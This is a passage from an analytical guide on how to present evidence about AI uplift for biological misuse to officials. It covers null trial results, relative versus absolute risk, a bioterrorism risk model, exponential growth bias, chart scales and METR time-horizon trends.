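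The trial's limits are a reason not to lower concern further. It tested only some of the abilities needed to cause harm, its participants may not have used the models well, and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that the tested models made. Outside developers can also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. The trial is therefore a good reason to worry less about novices using mid-2025 models, but only a weak one to worry less about other users or later models.

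### The null result penalty

Some people make the opposite mistake and treat a null result as a sign of poor research. *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 480 economists from leading departments. Each economist read descriptions of four hypothetical studies. The researchers randomly varied whether the main effect was large and significant or close to zero, while keeping the sample size and precision the same. The economists thought a study with a null result was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, and they rated it lower in quality and importance. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did.

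In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers judged the null studies to be much less precise, although the precision was identical. Even trained people seem to take "no effect" as a sign of noise. The publication penalty grew by 6.3 points when the description said that experts had predicted a large effect. It may also have grown when the description gave a P value instead of a standard error, which measures precision directly. That increase of 3.7 points was not quite significant, but the P value clearly lowered the quality ratings.

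The Active Site trial met both conditions that made the penalty worse, because experts had expected a larger effect and summaries usually lead with the lack of a significant difference. If the penalty carries over to officials, it would add to the halo effect that Spohn and colleagues found and make a large randomised trial look badly done. Officials would be right, though, to think this result is imprecise, whereas the null studies in the experiments with economists were as precise as the others.

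I am not sure how strongly the penalty would apply to officials. Only 3.4 per cent of the economists invited took part, and they were mostly judging what journals would publish. An official who does not want to regulate may welcome a null result. A briefer cannot know in advance whether an official will dismiss the trial or find it too reassuring, but in both cases it helps to replace "no significant difference" with the number of people who finished in each group and the range of effects that the data still allow.

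### When "no evidence" sounds like "safe"

The best-known case of official reassurance going wrong is the British government's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease in cattle. For years the government told the public that beef was safe. In August 1995 Altman and Bland listed the possible transmission of BSE from cows among the risks for which people commonly said there was no evidence. They asked whether anyone could be comfortable taking that to mean the risk was absent or negligible. Seven months later, on 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably infected people.

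According to the *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), from the public BSE Inquiry later chaired by Lord Phillips, officials did not conceal the growing knowledge that cast doubt on the theory that BSE would behave like scrapie, a similar disease in sheep that is not known to infect people. But they did not tell the public that transmission to humans now seemed more likely than before. Some of their statements that beef was safe also failed to mention that this advice assumed everyone was properly following the precautions introduced in case BSE could infect humans, so people took the statements to mean that BSE could not infect them at all. The inquiry judged that this impression was a significant factor in the public's feeling of betrayal in 1996.

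The null result on uplift could be misunderstood in the same way. It comes from a trial of novices over eight weeks with the models of mid-2025, and those details get lost when one official repeats the result to another. The inquiry's criticism about changing likelihoods also applies, because an official who heard in early 2026 that novices got little help from AI needs to be told when the experts' view changes, even if nobody has asked.

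The comparison with BSE has limits. Researchers could not randomly expose people to BSE, so statements about the risk to humans rested on indirect evidence. Uplift, however, has been tested in a randomised trial, and it is wrong to describe that trial as "no evidence". The models in the trial also ran without safety classifiers, so the null result, unlike the assurances about beef, did not depend on people following precautions.

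### Three ways to word the result

Here is a sentence that an official might well hear:

> "A major trial found no evidence that AI helps novices in the laboratory."

This is misleading because it presents an imprecise result as a reassuring one. It also leaves out the date and the evidence that the LLM group got further on most of the steps. The mistake is easy to make because Hong and colleagues themselves write in their discussion that access to LLMs "did not improve completion" of the core tasks. They add that the low numbers limit what the result can tell us, but a hurried reader may copy only the first statement.

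The same trial can also produce an alarming sentence:

> "AI made novices 42 per cent more likely to succeed at laboratory tasks."

The figure is real, but it is an estimate for a typical task from an analysis that the team chose after the trial. The sentence leaves out the interval, which runs from 0.74 to 2.62 and so includes the possibility that LLMs made novices less successful. It also leaves out that slightly fewer people in the LLM group completed the core tasks.

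An accurate version takes longer:

> In a 2025 trial, novices had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 who used the AI models of that time succeeded, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. So few succeeded that the results are consistent with AI making no difference or doubling a novice's chance of success, though a much larger benefit is unlikely. The AI group did get further on most of the intermediate steps. The trial did not test trained scientists or newer models.

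Nobody has tested these wordings on officials, and some will find the accurate one too long. The sentence about steps can be cut first, since it is the least likely to change a decision. Even the shortest version should keep the date and the word "novices", because without them officials can't tell which models or people the result applies to.

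## Turning a ratio into an absolute risk

Most studies of uplift report a ratio, which compares two rates but does not reveal how high either of them is. To recover the missing information, a briefer needs the baseline, which is the rate without AI. If *p*₀ is the baseline and *p*₁ is the rate with AI:

risk ratio = *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀

absolute difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀ = *p*₀ × (risk ratio − 1)

people per extra success = 1 ÷ absolute difference

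If 30 per cent of people succeed without AI, a ratio of 2 means that 60 per cent succeed with it, or about one extra success for every three users. If only 1 in 10,000 succeeds without AI, the same ratio means one extra success for every 10,000 users. The James Lind Library, an online resource on testing treatments, gives the example of a treatment that halves the risk of an illness but also has harms. The treatment may be worth having if 2 people in 100 would otherwise fall ill, but not if 2 in 10,000 would.

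The baseline also limits how large the ratio can be, because no rate can exceed 100 per cent. A baseline of 50 per cent allows a ratio of at most 2, and a baseline of 5 per cent allows at most 20, so very large ratios can come only from tasks that people mostly fail without help.

### How people react to a ratio

In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer "third-generation" contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots, and many women stopped taking the pill. In *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues give the absolute risk as about 1 in 7,000 for women on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 for women on the newer ones. They cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year, and note that pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the newer pills.

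The warning was roughly right about the ratio. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths* reports that studies since 1995 have found a higher risk with third-generation pills. *Ischemic Stroke in Women* cites a meta-analysis that put the ratio at 1.7, and gives the risk for pill users in general as 2 to 3 per 10,000 a year. On a baseline of 2 per 10,000, a ratio of 1.7 adds between one and two cases a year per 10,000 women.

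The manufacturers fairly blamed the scare on missing context, but they also had a reason to want the risk to look small. *A Tale as Old as Time* reports that by the end of 1998 three studies without industry sponsorship had found the higher risk, and three sponsored ones had not. Saying too little about a small risk can also cause alarm. In France, few users knew about the risk of clots, and doctors seem to have underestimated it. There was an uproar in December 2012, when a young woman who had had a stroke while taking a third-generation pill sued the manufacturer and the regulator.

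Experiments confirm that ratios make effects look bigger. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives an example in which "Screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by 25 per cent" and "one woman fewer in 1,000 will die of it" describe the same data. *A Meta-analysis of the Effects of Presenting Treatment Benefits in Different Formats* (Covey, 2007) combined 31 experiments from 24 articles and found that patients and health professionals rated treatments more favourably when they saw the relative figure. The size of the effect varied widely, mostly with the exact wording.

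Cochrane's larger 2011 review, *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, covered 35 studies. Readers perceived differences in risk as larger when expressed in relative rather than absolute terms (by 0.41 standard deviations) and found them more persuasive (by 0.66). They understood the two formats about equally well (a difference of 0.02), so the extra persuasion did not come from better understanding. Professionals and consumers reacted alike, which gives some reason to expect the same of officials. However, none of the studies included policymakers or measured what people did afterwards.

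Most of these experiments concerned benefits, whereas uplift is an increase in risk. The closest match is a survey experiment, *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, about a medicine that doubled the risk of breast cancer. When respondents saw only the relative figure, the share recommending the medicine fell by more than two-thirds. When they saw the absolute risks, which were very low, the share fell by less.

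Absolute numbers don't solve the problem on their own. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, most dentists misread the benefit of a treatment in both formats because they ignored the baseline. Told that 4 per cent of untreated patients would lose several teeth and that treatment was 25 per cent effective, many concluded that it would save 25 patients in 100, when the right answer was one. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of decision aids, describes a format that shows the baseline first and then the number of extra cases. This format lowered perceived risk in at least one study. People also respond more strongly to charts showing only the number affected than to charts showing everyone, according to Vanderbilt University's *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), which summarises a review of more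 than 100 studies.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The summary of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the results section, the interval is for an odds ratio, which is not a ratio of accuracies. At the internet group's accuracy of about 5 per cent, the odds of a right answer are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of about 18 per cent, close to the researchers' own adjusted figure. The conversion is:

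risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ × odds ratio)

An odds ratio of 4.16 is a risk ratio of about 3.6 when the baseline is 5 per cent, but only 1.6 when it is 50 per cent. If the 5 per cent is exact, the interval means that LLMs raised novices' accuracy to between 12 and 27 per cent. A briefer could say that novices got about 5 questions in 100 right with the internet and about 18 with AI. That is a large improvement, but novices with AI still got more than 80 wrong.

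The average also hides large differences between tests:

| Test | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +23 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +31 |
| Best result on a coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61 |
| Long-form virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −5 |

The virology test has the largest ratio but a much smaller gain in points than the coding task. One reason for the large ratio is that participants had to pick out every correct statement and no wrong ones. Someone guessing at random on a question with four statements would do that one time in 16, so the internet group's 5 per cent was little or no better than guessing. Even a small gain in points can multiply a score that low. More lenient marking would probably shrink the ratio. It would not remove the benefit,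 because the LLM group also did better on a measure that gave credit for partly correct answers.

LLMs gave no significant advantage on the long-form task, for which the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If so, part of the uplift on other tests came from finding the right source, and the uplift would be smaller against a better-informed comparison group.

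The study was also smaller than its narrow-looking interval suggests. Ten people without science degrees answered all the written questions, switching between the two conditions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks. Participants knew which condition they were in, and some had tested LLMs before.

### Scores in company reports

AI companies publish similar figures in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. Its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists in which the scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of 1.73 and a difference of 0.27.

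These ratios are not enough to rank the two models. A ratio of 1.97 could mean a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 or from 0.45 to 0.89. With a baseline of 0.37, a perfect score of 1 would give a ratio of only 2.7. The highest possible ratio falls as the comparison group's score rises, so a better model may show a smaller ratio. Anyone who receives a ratio from a company should ask for both scores.

Another problem is that the scores measure how much of a marking scheme a written answer satisfied, rather than a probability. A plan can earn most of the marks and still fail because of a single serious mistake. In the Mythos Preview trial, the assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. An increase from 0.37 to 0.64 therefore does not mean that 27 more people in 100 could carry out the work, and the number who could may have been zero in both groups.

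### From a trial result to deaths per year

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, tries to convert uplift into a yearly risk. It considers only attacks by one to five people, not directed by any organisation, that start an epidemic killing more than 10,000. The main estimate is for a future AI system that enables 10 more science graduates in every 100 to make a known virus in a laboratory, and also helps them plan. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, such a system would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. This would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion at the value US agencies place on a life.

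The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the means, the share who could make the virus, the share of those who would overcome practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. Where two figures appear below, the second is for the world with the AI system.

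| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years (product of the rows above) | 6 → 12 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.5 → 10 |

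The bottom row adds up to about 8 attacks per 1,000 years without the AI system and 57 with it. Righetti assumes that one attack in five would become an epidemic, which gives yearly chances of about 0.16 and 1.1 per cent, close to the published results. Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who "would still be caught", but the formula treats it as the share who succeed. The summary table also gives 33 per cent where the body of the report gives 26.

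In Righetti's table, the 10-point rise in graduates' success rate accounts for only part of the increase in yearly risk. Righetti also assumes that the AI system would double the success rate of PhDs, multiply that of other people by ten, and make graduates and others twice as willing to try. If only the graduates' success rate changes, from 1 to 11 per cent, the yearly chance rises to about 0.5 per cent, and that rise is roughly a third of the full increase. The extra assumptions are plausible, since better odds might well tempt more people, but a laboratory trial of novices would not test them. Reports to officials should therefore not claim that a 10-point result in a trial means a 1 per cent yearly risk.

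If the 2025 trial's smaller pooled estimate of 1.42 applied to graduates and other people, and nothing else in the model changed, the yearly chance would rise only from 0.16 to 0.18 per cent. That estimate was for one typical task, so applying it to a whole project is a rough guess.

The death figures also need correcting because they are medians, or middle results, from a simulation. Righetti repeatedly drew each input at random from its plausible range and reported a median of 2,000 deaths a year without the AI system and 14,000 with it. "Expected deaths" normally means the average, which is higher here because a few simulated epidemics are enormous. Multiplying the published 0.9-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic by the assumed 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 22,500 extra deaths a year, nearly twice the headline figure of 12,000.

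### How far the estimates differ

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records to review the model. With the AI system, their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and their median estimate of yearly deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Among the six experts alone, the chance rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent and deaths from 5,000 to 7,000. By the experts' estimates, the AI system would therefore add about 2,000 deaths a year, a sixth of Righetti's figure, although their probabilities were broadly similar to Righetti's.

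Even this agreement is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered. For some inputs, one reviewer's 90 per cent range did not overlap with another's. Righetti's 90 per cent range for deaths a year is 1,200 to 305,000 with the AI system and 146 to 35,000 without it, so the two ranges overlap considerably.

The weakest input is how many people would try. In Righetti's comparison, past cases of people seeking biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Attempts to assassinate US presidents, which Righetti used as a stand-in for rare political violence, suggest about 0.1 per million. Answers from a separate survey of experts and forecasters ran as high as 100 per million, though Righetti suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question. The model uses 0.03. Righetti expects more research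 to narrow this input less than the others, but notes that government agencies may hold private information about foiled or unreported plots. An official who receives the briefing may therefore be better able than the briefer to improve the estimate.

### When the ratio is the better number

These uncertainties are a reason to keep the ratio. If Righetti's estimate of how many people would try is ten times too high for every group, the AI system raises the yearly chance from 0.016 to 0.11 per cent instead of from 0.16 to 1.1, but it still multiplies the risk by seven. Any error that changes the risk by the same factor with and without the AI system cancels out of the ratio and remains in the estimated deaths.

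The error does not cancel if it differs between groups. Experts and forecasters in the survey thought biology PhDs were far more likely than other people to attempt an attack, by a wider margin than Righetti assumes. If PhDs are ten times as likely to try as in the model, and the other groups are unchanged, the AI system multiplies the risk by only about 2.6. The absolute risk would then be higher both with and without AI. The importance of uplift to novices therefore depends partly on how dangerous the experts already are.

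Medical researchers have long used ratios to apply a result from one population to another. Relative effects are on average more consistent across populations than absolute ones, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*. Barratt (2004), in a teaching guide for clinicians, explains how to apply a known relative effect to an estimate of a patient's risk. A briefer can do the same with uplift by giving the measured ratio and then the absolute change at low, middle and high baselines. This method assumes that the ratio holds at each baseline, which medical researchers can check against many trials. There are too few trials of AI uplift to check it, and the four results in the computer-task study above, from 0.9 to 5.4, suggest that the ratio varies a lot between tasks.

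A small absolute number can also make a catastrophe look routine. Someone who dreads a pandemic may ignore its probability, but an official comparing budget lines may make the opposite mistake and read "12,000 deaths a year" as something like a bad flu season. In Righetti's model, most years have no such epidemic, and in rare years one kills between 100,000 and 10 million people. With the AI system, the probability is 1.05 per cent a year, so the chance of at least one in a decade is about 10 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent without it. Whether that justifies a rule also depends on what the rule would cost and how much of the loss it would prevent.

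The average number of deaths depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of the estimates that Righetti collected for the average epidemic fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they drop to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if epidemics killing more than 100 million are left out. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 per cent, so an official who saw only the probabilities would think little had changed, but the median number of deaths rises from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

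## Showing growth so that it is understood

Righetti's estimates concern one future AI system, but officials also have to judge how soon such a system might arrive. Some measures of AI ability grow exponentially, meaning by a roughly constant factor in each period, and people are bad at picturing where that leads. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and the COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an urgent reason to test better ways of explaining exponential growth.

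A quantity that grows exponentially has a fixed doubling time. If it grows by a proportion *r* in each period:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *r*)

growth factor after time *t* = 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time)

An epidemic that grows by 26 per cent a day doubles every three days. Exponential growth can look harmless for a long time. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to how epidemics grow, uses the example of one drop of water in an otherwise empty Olympic swimming pool, with the number of drops doubling every ten seconds. After five minutes the pool is about 1.5 per cent full, and a minute later it overflows.

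### The size of the error

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor. In classic experiments published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a growing series as numbers or a graph and asked them to continue it by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one of these experiments, 90 per cent of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

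A simple model describes these answers well. If a series follows *y* = e^(*bx*), each step multiplies it by e^*b*. People continue it as though each step multiplied it by

α × e^(β*b*)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. Suppose a series doubles at every step, so that *b* is 0.69. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would continue it at about 15 per cent a step. After five steps the true series has multiplied by 32 and theirs by 2. On this account people underestimate the growth rate, then apply their wrong rate consistently. Showing them more of the series does not help, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*.

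Showing growth as a decreasing series helps people understand it. A growing population, for instance, can be shown as shrinking space per person. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people misjudged exponential growth considerably less when they saw decreasing series, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers answered correctly.

### Two attempts at correction during COVID-19

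*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in late March 2020, when US cases were rising steeply. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their guesses formed nearly a straight line. They underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

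In the second study, some participants first read three sentences with a warning that many people wrongly assume steady growth and the fact that US cases kept doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more (P = 0.019). But the control group never learned the doubling time, so that fact may have mattered more than the warning.

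The third study removed that problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time, then asking them to estimate the number of cases 15 days later. Some had to estimate in three-day steps, and their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of people who answered in one go. They also gave more support to distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024). The P value suggests that the extra support was not a fluke, but it doesn't show that it was large.

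The working paper *Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic* found, to the contrary, that people who understood exponential growth better were no more likely to keep their distance from others, and that worry predicted their behaviour much better. That study compared people who already differed in understanding, whereas Lammers and colleagues changed the understanding themselves, so both results can be true. In any case, briefers should judge their success by whether the official can say roughly where the growth leads, not by whether the official supports a policy.

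Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested different ways of describing the same growth. They asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none studying science or engineering, about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Cases would grow by 26 per cent a day without countermeasures and by 9 per cent with them. Students read either these growth rates or the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days, and answered in either cases or days, without calculators.

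| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rates | Median answer, doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days without measures | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases the measures would avoid in 30 days | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days until 1 million cases without measures | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days the measures would gain | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Expressing growth as doubling times made the median estimate of cases 17 times larger, though it was still only a quarter of the true number. People answered the questions about time much more accurately, but errors on those questions are also smaller by nature. Someone who answers 40 days instead of 30 is wrong by a third, while the same mistake expressed in cases is tenfold. Someone who vaguely guessed "about a month" would also have answered 30 days correctly. Still, officials often need to know how much time there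 is, and people can give a usable answer to that.

Knowing about the bias did not stop the students from showing it. Among those who answered in cases, 83 per cent of the growth-rate group and 91 per cent of the doubling-time group believed that other people would guess too low, yet most of them guessed too low themselves. Merely warning officials about exponential growth bias probably achieves very little. The three sentences that worked for Lammers and colleagues also contained a doubling time.

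### The dispute over chart scales

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis, they stand for equal multiples, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth appears as a steepening curve on a linear axis and a straight line on a logarithmic one. Newspapers used both during the pandemic, and researchers disagree about which one readers should see.

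In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents the country's COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and asked in which of two successive weeks deaths had risen more (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). The coefficients they report imply that about 84 per cent of the linear group answered correctly but only 41 per cent of the logarithmic group, which is worse than guessing. On the logarithmic chart the earlier week looks steeper because deaths grew by a larger factor, although more people died in the later week. The gap was wider for an invented disease, at about 92 against 10 per cent.

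The linear group also forecast the next week's total better, though not well. The researchers counted about 41 per cent of its forecasts as accurate, compared with 30 per cent for the logarithmic group, whose forecasts were too high on average.

Romano and colleagues also report that the scale changed policy preferences, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The two groups barely differed on any of the policy questions until the researchers adjusted for other variables, including participants' answers to the comprehension questions. The scale had changed those answers, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can produce differences the treatment did not cause. The adjusted differences also pointed in different directions. The linear group wanted businesses to stay closed for longer but gave less support to closing them in the first place.

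*Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) found a more consistent pattern. People who saw logarithmic charts predicted growth less accurately, considered COVID-19 less dangerous, and were less willing to support restrictions or take precautions. Education reduced these effects but did not remove them.

On the other side, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. The three groups supported the instruction to stay at home about equally and expected to return to work at about the same time. But 54 per cent of respondents gave the instruction full marks, which left little room for a chart to raise support. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or seen plenty of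 both charts, and they warn against assuming that the result holds elsewhere. Few officials can have seen as many charts of AI progress as Canadians had seen of COVID-19, so the null result is a poor guide to how a briefing would go. The study also measured attitudes, not understanding, so it does not contradict the comprehension gap in the American study.

An experiment reported in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* favours the logarithmic chart, which helped people anticipate where an epidemic was heading, at least at growth rates of around 31 per cent. Their predictions did not depend on the range of the axis. This is probably because exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and people are good at extending straight lines. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people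 and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias.

Much of this dispute arises because the studies tested different tasks. Romano and colleagues asked which week had added more deaths, which readers can see directly on a linear chart but have to calculate from a logarithmic one. Logarithmic charts are most useful for extending a trend that grows at a constant rate. Ryan and Evers found that people made worse predictions with logarithmic axes too, so the difference in tasks does not explain every result, but the choice of chart still depends on what the official needs to see.

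### Worked example: tasks that double in length every 3.6 months

The best-known exponential chart in AI comes from METR. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It does not show how long the model itself can keep working. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review thought people had often misread the earlier version of the chart.

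*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. That is 3.3 doublings a year (12 ÷ 3.6), or roughly tenfold annual growth (2^3.3 ≈ 10). The same growth is 21 per cent a month, which sounds much slower and is probably the worst way to describe it to an official.

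The stepwise method from the third study by Lammers and colleagues is easy to apply here. The table starts from a one-hour task and compares doubling with adding the first increase each time, which is what people tend to imagine.

| Months from the start | 0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 14.4 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, if the horizon keeps doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Hours, if it adds one hour each time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

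The chart measures performance on software tasks, not biology. METR's tasks are mostly ones in which researchers can check success. In the same update, the models did less well where the work needed judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Laboratory work requires both judgment and manual skill. An official who sees the chart in a briefing on biological risk may conclude that uplift grows tenfold a year, which nobody has measured, so "software tasks, not biology" belongs in the chart's title.

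The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, whereas one plausible systematic error would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not change how fast they double. Because growth compounds, though, a 10 per cent error in the doubling time means that estimated growth of tenfold a year could be anything from 8-fold to 13-fold.

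### When the correction goes too far

All these techniques assume that the quantity is growing exponentially and will continue to. Scores on biology tests cannot keep doubling, because they stop at 100 per cent, and a ten-point rise does not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmark scores can show which model is better but not how many times better. A doubling time for a test score is therefore meaningless, and teaching officials to see exponential growth in one would mislead them.

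Even true exponential growth usually ends. *On COVID-19 Modelling* recommends that the media say, whenever they give a doubling time, that it makes sense only while the growth is exponential. Lammers and colleagues, for example, described US cases to their participants as doubling every three days and continuing to do so, which was a fair summary at the time. At that rate, cases would have grown a thousandfold in a month, from 200,000 at the end of March to 200 million by the end of April. But according to the figures in Romano and colleagues' paper, US deaths rose from 39,014 to 54,256 in the week to 25 April, a doubling time of about two weeks. People who expect growth to slow down are often right, and part of what experimenters count as bias may be that expectation.

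A format can reduce underestimates by pushing everyone's guesses upwards. Schonger and Sele's scoring hides this risk because they counted only underestimates as biased. When growth was slow and students were given doubling times, their median estimate was 15,000 cases, slightly above the correct answer of 13,105.

Some observers already see over-extrapolation in AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates built on METR's curve with the time horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's, so the comparison shows the risk of applying the curve to other kinds of work, not that METR measured its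 own tasks badly. Laboratory biology is further from METR's tasks than anything Naam compared.

Forecasts of a slowdown can fail too. In February 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November the pace was still about tenfold a year.

### What to put in front of an official

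The safest format for an official is a doubling time together with the date by which the quantity would reach a level that matters to the decision. Schonger and Sele's students made the fewest underestimates with that combination, and it suits an official who has to compare the pace of AI with the time it takes to bring in a rule. The briefer should do the arithmetic, since even people with mathematical training get it wrong by intuition, and should give a slower pace alongside the current one so that the official doesn't take the trend as a promise:

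> On tests made up mostly of software tasks, not biology, the best public AI models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That task length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues, models will reach tasks that take a month of work (160 hours) in about nine months. If progress slows to its pre-2024 pace, they will take about 19 months.

Nobody has tested this wording on officials, and the students who did well with it were answering questions about an epidemic. A month's work is also an arbitrary level. For biology, the useful level would be a laboratory ability that officials had agreed to treat as a trigger, but there is no trend for that yet.

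Any chart in the briefing should have a linear axis, because most readers can tell from it how much has changed, although early growth will look flat. Romano and Sotis (2020), in *People do not understand logarithmic graphs used to visualize COVID-19*, recommend a linear scale or, failing that, both scales together. The logarithmic version is useful for staff who ask whether progress has slowed, because a slowdown bends the straight line on a logarithmic chart but is hard to spot on a steep linear curve.

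## Putting a past result next to a rising trend

The laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, and developers have since replaced the models its participants used. An official therefore has to weigh an old measurement against signs of change. This is easier with weather forecasts, because "30 per cent, up from 20" gives the level and the trend of one quantity. With uplift, the level comes from people working in a laboratory, while the trend comes from models answering test questions. A sentence that joins them can make readers think somebody has measured uplift twice and found it rising.

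Presenting a past result alongside a rising trend can also lead officials to dismiss one or the other. An official who hears that the trial used old models may disregard its result, and one who hears that high-scoring models didn't help novices in 2025 may start ignoring scores.

### How people read a revised forecast

People tend to treat a single revision to a forecast as the start of a trend. Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *When probabilities change*, call this the trend effect. When a forecast event has become more or less certain, people expect later forecasts to move further in the same direction.

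Five earlier experiments, mostly with climate forecasts, had established that people expect a revised estimate to keep moving in the same direction. In the first, 62 students in Oslo read that a climate scientist now expected the sea to rise 40 centimetres by 2100. Half read that the scientist's previous estimate had been 20 centimetres, and half that it had been 60. Asked what the scientist would conclude in ten years, the first group answered 50.1 centimetres on average and the second 36.9. When the current estimate was a 70 per cent chance of three degrees of warming, the students expected the next figure to be 75.4 per cent if the estimate had risen from 60, and 62.2 per cent if it had fallen from 80. Only 16 per cent of the answers matched the latest estimate.

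Staying with it is normally the right answer, because a good forecaster has already allowed for what the next piece of evidence might show:

current estimate = sum over possible findings of (chance of the finding × estimate after it)

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that today's models help novices substantially. A new trial might raise that estimate to 60 per cent or lower it to 20. If the expert gives the first result a one-in-four chance, the average estimate after the trial is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20, or 30 per cent, the same as before. An expert who expects the next estimate to be higher on average should raise the current one now.

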